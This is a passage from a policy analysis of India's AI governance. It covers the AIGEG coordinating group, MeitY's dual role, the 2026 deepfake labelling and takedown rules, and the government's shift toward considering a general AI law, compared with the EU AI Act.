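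The panel can only advise the group, which it briefs on new capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation, developments abroad and India's AI diplomacy. The Guidelines had suggested experts in law, public administration and national security as well as technology. The chair, a serving official, covers public administration, but the memorandum reserves no seat for an expert in law or national security, or for anyone who represents workers or consumers. The lack of a workers' representative is a serious gap because the panel advises on the labour market, and employers, who know which jobs they plan to automate, have little reason to consider what happens to the staff.

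Neither body appears to have produced much. By early December 2026 there was no public record of a meeting, a guideline or a list of uses to deploy, pilot or defer. It may be too early to judge the funding plan, because the officials who spoke to Aryan wanted measurable results within 12 to 18 months, or between April and October 2027. The apparent lack of a jobs assessment is harder to excuse, because the memorandum asks for one "in advance" and companies are already adopting AI.

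The officials also expected the AIGEG to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India. According to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026), Vaishnaw said in October that AI needs regulation, and he spoke about skills and about leaving no section of society behind. These topics seem to match the group's remit, but he is also the minister responsible for AI, so his speech is weak evidence that the group has been active.

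The day after that speech, a parliamentary committee's views on technology policy reached the press. The committee was surprised that India has no single written strategy linking technology with foreign policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026). It reportedly wants a public strategy, a new coordination body and a separate plan for technology diplomacy. India had created the AIGEG to coordinate AI governance six months earlier, but that doesn't answer the committee's complaint, which covers technology more broadly. The lack of a single written strategy also weakens the claim that AI governance has become strategic policy, since a government with a strategy has usually written it down.

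### Promoting an industry and overseeing it

MeitY's committee makes the ministry responsible for the "overall adoption and regulation of AI systems". The usual objection to combining these roles is that promotion takes priority over regulation. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Similarly, India's Department of Telecommunications ran the phone network while regulating its private competitors, until Parliament created a separate regulator in 1997 with the power to set tariffs.

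The conflict could easily arise in AI. Suppose AISI, the safety institute, tests an Indian model and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil. AISI is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which may have paid for the model's training and may be about to own a share in the company. The Mission belongs to MeitY, whose minister chairs the group that oversees AI governance. The finding could come out late or in very gentle language even if everyone involved is honest.

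The government responds that somebody has to coordinate. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* argues that the AIGEG will speed up decisions on problems that cut across sectors, while regulators keep their own domains. For example, a chatbot that sells health insurance by phone could involve the insurance and telecoms regulators, the data protection board and the consumer authorities. Each might assume that another was handling it, or they might give the firm conflicting instructions. MeitY's committee also pointed out that India has limited regulatory capacity and no lead regulator for new technologies. Splitting a small number of experts between two rival bodies could leave both weak.

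Independent regulators also limit the damage that a conflict of interest at MeitY could do. The RBI issued its guidance on lenders' models under its own powers, and would presumably have done so whoever chaired the AIGEG. There is no such protection where no sector regulator exists, as with general-purpose chatbots and most government uses of AI.

But this only shows that India needs a coordinating group, and MeitY doesn't have to run it. The AIGG would have coordinated just as many bodies, included the regulators, and had a chair whose office doesn't fund AI companies. Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the regulators' absence from the AIGEG has drawn public criticism. Leaving them out is a strange choice, since the group's first task includes coordinating them.

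One good reason to leave them out is that a central bank on a committee chaired by a minister may find it harder to refuse the minister. If that was the concern, keeping the PSA as chair would have reduced it.

The simplest improvement would probably be to leave the minister in charge of coordination but move AISI's testing out of the ministry, with a duty to publish the results. The minister could still settle disputes, and the public would find out about the Tamil model.

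Until then, the main outside check is parliament. Its IT committee plans to review AI safety in 2026–27, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026). The committee can question and embarrass officials, but its recommendations don't bind the government, and AI safety is one of 17 topics on its list for the year, along with deepfakes and semiconductors.

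### Wadhwani's four powers

In his keynote at the same conference, Romesh Wadhwani compared what drives AI policy in India and other powers. He said that AI "sits at the center of national security and geopolitics" in the United States, while China combines technological competition with political control and "mandatory adoption". He contrasted European rules with Indian flexibility and said that India focuses on economic growth, with large-scale deployment and retraining.

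This is useful as a rough guide, but Sood's description of Europe quickly became outdated. He pointed out that provisions of the EU's AI Act were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July. By the end of 2026, meanwhile, India's IT minister was calling for some rules.

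India doesn't fit Wadhwani's description neatly either. In Jayaraman's account, Sood linked AI to cyber resilience and supply chains as well as growth, and the AIGEG includes a representative of the national security staff. These are concerns Wadhwani attributed to Washington. Vaishnaw's message at the World Economic Forum was closer to Wadhwani's description of India. According to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*, the minister emphasised spreading AI widely and earning a return on it, along with techno-legal governance.

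Wadhwani's forecasts raise a harder problem for light regulation. He said there were fewer than five million AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in 2025, and expected their number to grow by more than 200 per cent a year for five years. At 200 per cent a year, five million agents would triple annually to reach about 1.2 billion, near the low end of his prediction that one to five billion agents could be running whole businesses within five years. He expects agents to go from helping human workers to surpassing them. His company, SymphonyAI, sells AI to businesses, which is a reason to treat his numbers with caution. But if he is even partly right, the AIGEG's work on jobs matters more than anything else in its remit, and retraining alone is a weak plan for a country with so many young people looking for work.

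### Cooperation with the United States

India wants American technology and investment, and CSIS published a specific proposal for cooperation in September. In *Distillation Under TRUST*, Thakker (2026) argues that capable Chinese open-weight models are winning over the Global South, which is a problem for both Washington and New Delhi. Thakker proposes a "corridor" between the two countries for distilling and spreading AI models. TRUST is a technology partnership that the two governments launched in February 2025.

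Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. An Indian company might put a million questions in Marathi to a leading American model, then train a much smaller model to give similar answers. The small model would be cheaper to run and need fewer chips, which India has to import. It would also give developing countries an alternative to Chinese models.

Sarvam's decision in November to offer Chinese models alongside its own suggests that the problem Thakker describes exists even inside India. The remedy would need the agreement of leading American AI companies as well as a deal between governments, because those companies generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing products. They would probably also want a say in where the distilled models go.

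India would gain some independence, because a company could keep using a distilled model even if Washington closed the corridor, though it couldn't count on getting the next one. The small model would also inherit some of the larger one's mistakes, perhaps including poor Marathi, and somebody in India would have to test for them. A corridor meant to compete with China might also make it harder for India to present itself as a voice for developing countries, many of which are happy to use Chinese models because they are free to download.

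India's external affairs ministry would normally lead on an agreement of this kind. It would need to agree on a position with MeitY, which funds the rival Indian models, but the external affairs ministry has no seat on the AIGEG.

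## Flexible guidance or binding law

According to IANS, Sood set India's approach against "rigid regulation". The phrase is the reporter's, and the story doesn't define it, but people who complain about rigid AI regulation usually have one of these in mind:

- a single AI law that covers every sector;
- licensing, which makes a company get official approval before it releases a model;
- rules for the technology itself, whatever people use it for;
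- any binding duty on companies that make or use AI.

Whether a country has an AI law doesn't determine how strictly it regulates AI. In an annex to the Guidelines, MeitY's committee describes Japan's AI law of May 2025, which relies on non-binding guidelines, and China's separate rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI. Japan's law hardly restricts anyone, while Chinese companies face strict rules that don't come from a single AI law.

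The committee opposed a general AI law for the time being. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing "unless deemed necessary", and wrote that India's approach "in general" is to govern AI's applications rather than the underlying technology. But it supported some binding duties. It wanted regulators to enforce existing law against AI companies, listed "binding rules" among the instruments they could choose, and recommended requiring human oversight, especially where AI runs critical infrastructure. IANS's summary therefore doesn't fit the policy if "rigid regulation" means any binding duty.

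India briefly tried licensing, one of the most rigid forms of AI regulation. In March 2024, 20 months before it published the Guidelines, MeitY directed companies to get the government's permission to deploy certain AI models, with immediate effect. The advisory "jolted the industry", according to the Carnegie Endowment, and Pattanaik writes that the requirement lasted about two weeks.

The distinction between applications and technology works well for a bank's loan model, which the RBI can regulate as part of lending, but less well for a general-purpose chatbot. The same model might advise a patient, draft a contract and write software that breaks into a hospital's computers. A health regulator could set rules for the medical advice, but it has no authority over the break-in and can't fix the model. The committee partly recognised the problem, writing that autonomous AI agents "may require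 us to rethink our current approaches to governance".

### "Innovation over Restraint"

The third sutra is milder than its title, "Innovation over Restraint", which sounds like permission to go ahead whatever the risk. The full sentence reads: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Read literally, the sutra is a tie-breaker. Suppose a regulator has to choose between two rules for software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. One makes hospitals wait six months for an official test. The other lets them start now if a doctor checks every result. If both rules would lead to the same number of missed tumours, the sutra favours starting now. If waiting would prevent ten missed tumours, other things aren't equal, and the regulator has to weigh those ten against the benefits of earlier use without help from the sutra.

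Exact ties are rare. More often, nobody knows how many tumours either rule would miss, and the committee doesn't say whether that counts as "equal". If it does, the sutra becomes a presumption in favour of going ahead, and anyone who wants a restriction has to prove harm first. That is close to the reverse of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying protection against serious damage. India's Supreme Court made that principle part of the country's environmental law in 1996, so Indian officials have experience with it.

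Some of the committee's other advice points towards a presumption. It wanted India to base its risk framework on "empirical evidence of harm" and asked regulators to prioritise cases of "real and present harm". But the advice to regulators continues with "or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being", which a regulator could rely on to act before any harm occurs.

The word "responsible" also limits the sutra, perhaps more than the committee intended. Few people want to restrain an innovation that everybody agrees is responsible. Disputes are usually about whether an innovation is responsible, which the sutra can't settle.

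The short version circulates more widely than the full sentence. The law firm AZB & Partners used it in the headline of *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025), and the government left out the qualifier in the key takeaways of its February 2026 explainer, published by the Press Information Bureau. An official who remembers only the title will think innovation always takes priority.

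### No separate law "at this stage"

MeitY's committee wrote that "at this stage" a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks". It reasoned that existing laws already deal with many of the harms. For example, someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person can face charges under the Information Technology Act (IT Act) and the criminal code.

The committee also saw "an urgent need" to look for gaps in existing law. One of its examples is the law against prenatal sex determination, which exists because some parents abort female foetuses. Software that analyses medical images could reveal a foetus's sex, so the committee wanted the government to review the law, which might need only a short amendment.

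A larger gap concerns liability for what AI generates. The IT Act, passed in 2000, protects an "intermediary" from liability for other people's content, as long as it doesn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. The term is broad enough to include cyber cafes. But an image generator makes the content itself, so the protection probably doesn't cover it, and the committee wanted an amendment to clarify this. Its action plan called for suggesting amendments in the short term, passing them in the medium term and drafting new laws in the long term.

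The government repeated the judgement to the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025, stating that "a new horizontal AI law is not required at this stage" ("horizontal" means covering all sectors). The claim in the statement's title, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), is hard to accept. The government conceded in the text that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. Because the Guidelines are non-binding, only older laws and sector regulators can stop a company from deploying a system. Where neither applies, the company can deploy it even if it is high-risk.

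The qualification "at this stage" was sensible, given how often the government had changed direction. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, according to the Carnegie Endowment, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". The short-lived permission rule came a year later.

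### Binding rules for deepfakes

On 10 February 2026, eleven days after Sood's talk, MeitY amended the IT Rules to impose binding duties on platforms that carry AI-generated content. The ministry used its rule-making powers under the IT Act, as Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026) explains, so Parliament didn't have to pass a new law. The rules apply to intermediaries, which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) defines as anyone who receives, stores or sends information for someone else.

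The rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video created or altered by computer to look or sound real. The definition excludes text, so a chatbot's false written story about a politician would not need a label, although other laws might apply. *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified* (Raghuvanshi, 2026) lists further exclusions, including routine editing, accessibility tools and academic use.

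Suppose someone makes a fake video in which a candidate withdraws from a state election the night before the vote. The rules should work roughly like this:

1. The service that generates the video adds a prominent label and embeds metadata or another marker of its origin.
2. When the user uploads the video, the platform asks whether it is synthetic and checks the answer.
3. The platform shows the label and prevents anyone from removing it.
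4. If a court or an authorised government body orders the video's removal, the platform has three hours to comply.
5. If the platform fails in these duties, it risks losing its legal protection and becoming liable for the video.

Platforms also have to look for illegal synthetic material themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026).

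A forger can avoid the first three steps by generating the video on a home computer, leaving out the label and lying when uploading it. The platform then depends on detection software, which may miss the video. The three hours also start only when the order arrives. If officials take until morning to issue one, many people will already have voted.

Labels may also help forgers who avoid the system, because if most synthetic videos carry a label, viewers may assume that a video without one is genuine.

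The short deadline also applies to speech that doesn't involve AI. MeitY cut the removal times for all content from between 24 and 36 hours to two or three hours, according to a newspaper explainer, *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). A platform ordered to remove a satirical video of a minister has little time to check whether the order is lawful. It could lose its legal protection by refusing and loses almost nothing by deleting the video, so the arrangement depends on the authorities issuing good orders.

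The government introduced all this quickly, giving companies ten days before the rules took effect on 20 February. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) called this "an aggressive timeline". MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, corrected a passage that cited India's code of criminal procedure but left out the criminal code.

### Whether the deepfake rules are "trust-based"

Mandatory labelling and a rigid three-hour limit don't fit trust-based governance if that means trusting companies to behave well. They fit better if the aim is to give the public good reasons for trust, because a reliable label is evidence that an ordinary viewer can use.

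They also pass the tests that MeitY's committee set for regulators. Deepfakes do real and present harm, and the committee had called for "immediate action" on them. But it had recommended a slower route, in which experts would develop and rigorously test standards for authenticating content, and the proposed AIGG would review the law. According to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), the government published its draft rules in October 2025, before it released the Guidelines. It finished the rules before it had set up any coordinating group. A binding rule on AI was therefore well advanced when Sood spoke in January, though neither report of his talk mentions it.

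The labelling duty only loosely follows the principle of regulating uses rather than technology. A realistic AI-generated crowd in a soft drink advertisement does no harm, but it needs a label because of how the advertiser made it. The removal duty follows the principle more closely because it depends on whether the content is unlawful.

Courts were also acting on deepfakes under older law. On 21 April 2026 the Delhi High Court, without first hearing the other side, barred people from using AI to exploit the name, image and voice of the film star Allu Arjun. Nadkarni sees this and similar rulings as a sign that judges are comfortable handling AI harms with existing law. That supports the government's case, but a schoolgirl whose classmates circulate a fake nude picture of her probably can't afford to go to the High Court as a film star can, and she gains more from a rule requiring quick removal.

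A second set of draft amendments from MeitY, open for comment until 7 May, would go further by requiring platforms to comply with the ministry's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines or risk losing their legal protection, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). Each advisory would have to be in writing and state its legal basis and scope. The amendments were still in draft in July.

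If the ministry adopts the proposal, platforms will see little difference between guidance and law. An advisory like the one issued in March 2024 could bind any platform it covered, provided the ministry could find a legal basis for it. The ministry could still change an advisory in a fortnight, but companies would have to comply with it.

Official requests can have a similar effect. In November the government was considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid the most advanced foreign ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). A company that sells mainly to the defence ministry would find such a request hard to refuse.

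### How the government came round to a law

When MeitY released the Guidelines, Krishnan stressed that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation. He explained the position at greater length to CSIS on 8 December 2025, seven weeks before Sood addressed the think tank. "We don't want to rush headlong into any tight regulation on AI," he said. He argued that existing law covered some problems and that it was "a little premature to legislate" in other areas. He added that "if need be we will regulate", at an appropriate stage and after seeing how such laws had worked in other countries.

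By June 2026 Vaishnaw was signalling that India might need AI legislation. On 3 July Krishnan was more direct, telling reporters, "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He thought existing law had coped with early problems such as deepfakes but might not cope with newer threats. He said that he and the minister had always planned to consider regulation when the time was right, and "it appears that the time is getting right". He was speaking at a cybersecurity event, where he also discussed Chinese apps that people had misused to disable electric rickshaws remotely.

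Six days later, he said the government would start talking to interested groups and drafting. Nadkarni saw this as more than a routine consultation because it suggested the government was testing whether its existing laws were enough.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework and promised a "regulation-focused consultation paper" within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He called safety "the most important point" and said the paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills. He kept much of the older policy in the same speech, saying that AI "cannot be regulated by law alone" and needs a techno-legal solution, and that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks.

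He made his clearest statement on 23 October at a conference in New Delhi. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he said AI's risks now warrant a law and additional regulation. The exact wording is uncertain because this is the reporter's paraphrase in a minor outlet, but the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi also reported that consultations on legislation would begin within weeks. He didn't explain what had changed his mind or set out any duties for the sectors he named, which included banking and insurance.

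The month ended on 8 November with no consultation paper published. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY was blaming the delay on developments in advanced AI models, at a time of global concern about AI and encryption. New capabilities may well have given the ministry more to cover, but the models will keep changing, so the same reason could justify delay indefinitely. A consultation paper is meant to find out what other people think, so it doesn't have to be right about everything.

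Sood doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the proposed law. He was still active in AI policy, as he spoke at the launch of the DEPA handbook a week after Vaishnaw's October statement, but an adviser would be unlikely to contradict a minister in public.

### A reversal or a planned review

These events could mean that the government abandoned the position Sood presented in January. EconoTimes correctly calls Vaishnaw's remarks a change in the government's stated position, since the same law can't be "not required" and "warranted" at once.

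The other reading is that the position always included a review, and the review took effect. Krishnan essentially made this defence in July, and his December interview supports it, because he told CSIS then that the government might regulate later. MeitY's committee based its judgement on current risks and expected to revisit it. It mentioned AI agents and loss of control, which fits the ministry's later talk of advanced models. It also wrote that binding enforcement might be necessary after an initial phase of voluntary compliance, and suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months. Vaishnaw's October speeches fell within that period, although a compliance schedule isn't a law.

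It helps to separate the four meanings of rigid regulation again:

| | Guidelines, November 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One law for all AI | Not needed "at this stage" | Minister in favour, no draft published |
| Licensing before release | Avoid "unless deemed necessary" | No public proposal |
| Rules for the technology itself | Avoided "in general" | Labels for realistic synthetic media |
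| Binding duties | Accepted | Deepfake rules in force |

The government has clearly changed its mind only about a general law, and its earlier judgement on that question had the most explicit time limit. Based on the wording alone, the change is better read as a planned review.

But "at this stage" is compatible with a law five weeks or five years later, so almost anything the government did would have been consistent with it. A company that relied on the January position when deciding to invest in India could not have known how long that stage would last.

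The government also skipped most of the steps that the committee had put before new laws, which were to analyse the gaps in existing law, build an Indian framework for assessing risk and collect evidence from an incident database. There is little public sign that any of these was finished when Vaishnaw called for a law. He may be right about the risks, and waiting for a perfect database would have been foolish when AI was advancing this fast. Still, a review that follows the plan ought to come with a published assessment of what has changed, which the consultation paper could provide. Sood's account of a flexible system will hold up fairly well if the paper proposes targeted duties for risky uses and explains why older laws fall short, but a proposal to require official approval for every new model would be hard to describe as a review.

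### What Europe's law would require

The EU's AI Act is the usual example of what India wanted to avoid. It sorts AI by risk, banning a few practices such as social scoring, putting heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requiring disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes, and leaving most other software alone. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

The Act is a single binding statute, and its duties on general-purpose models regulate the technology as well as its uses. But developers of most high-risk systems assess their own products against the legal requirements instead of applying for a licence. For these systems, Europe also relies on self-certification, the method India's committee favoured, but developers who break the requirements can face large fines.

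Both of the main Indian cases of AI harm discussed so far would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which lists credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The company that sold the bank its loan model would have to examine its training data for bias and design the system so that people could oversee it. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation. A state that used a program like Samagra Vedika would have duties too, because the Act applies to public authorities.

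None of these duties is in force yet. The EU postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready.

Supporters of India's approach can fairly take Europe's postponement as a warning against passing detailed rules before anyone knows how to meet them. India would face the same difficulty because it doesn't yet have its own standards on fairness and authentication. But the postponement also weakens Krishnan's argument for waiting to see how laws work elsewhere. Europe's most relevant rules won't produce much evidence until 2028, and India would have to leave its own gaps open until then. India could avoid some of the problem by starting with duties that need no elaborate standard, such as telling people when a computer helped make the decision to refuse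 them and letting them ask for a human review.

### What critics want in an Indian law

Pattanaik argues that the content of the law matters more than whether it passes. He wants it to bind the state as well as companies, borrow Europe's risk tiers, and build on India's digital public infrastructure. He also wants Parliament to vote on it. One ministry issues most of India's current AI rules under the IT Act, which makes them easy to issue and just as easy to reverse, as happened with the permission rule of March 2024.

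The government has to lay rules made under the IT Act before both houses of Parliament, which can change or annul them. But the rules take effect without a vote, and nobody has to defend them in a debate. A statute would be slower to pass and harder to withdraw after two weeks of complaints from industry, which would help people who need lasting rights but make a bad rule harder to correct. Parliament could reduce that risk by putting the basic rights in the statute and leaving technical details, such as the format of a label, to rules that the ministry can update.

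Other critics, including Ravindran and Joshi, want binding rules for the most capable models. Padmanabhuni's proposed regulator could delay a release, which comes close to licensing. The Guidelines discouraged licensing but didn't rule it out. Mangalwedhe's idea of binding only the organisations that use AI for sensitive decisions would avoid licensing.

In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, makes a more general case for moving from guidance to law. It warns that treating voluntary commitments as permanent leads to a decade of promises without enforceable accountability. India's committee would probably agree, since it expected some of its voluntary measures to become mandatory.

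Vaishnaw's list of topics for the consultation paper covers some of these demands, particularly on safety. The reported list doesn't include the government's own use of AI, although he discussed it in the same speech. The New Indian Express reports that the government will approve a pool of companies that can bid to supply AI to its departments. Those departments could soon be using many more systems like the one in Telangana. Under the topics announced so far, a family that wrongly lost its rice would still have no new right to make an official review the decision.
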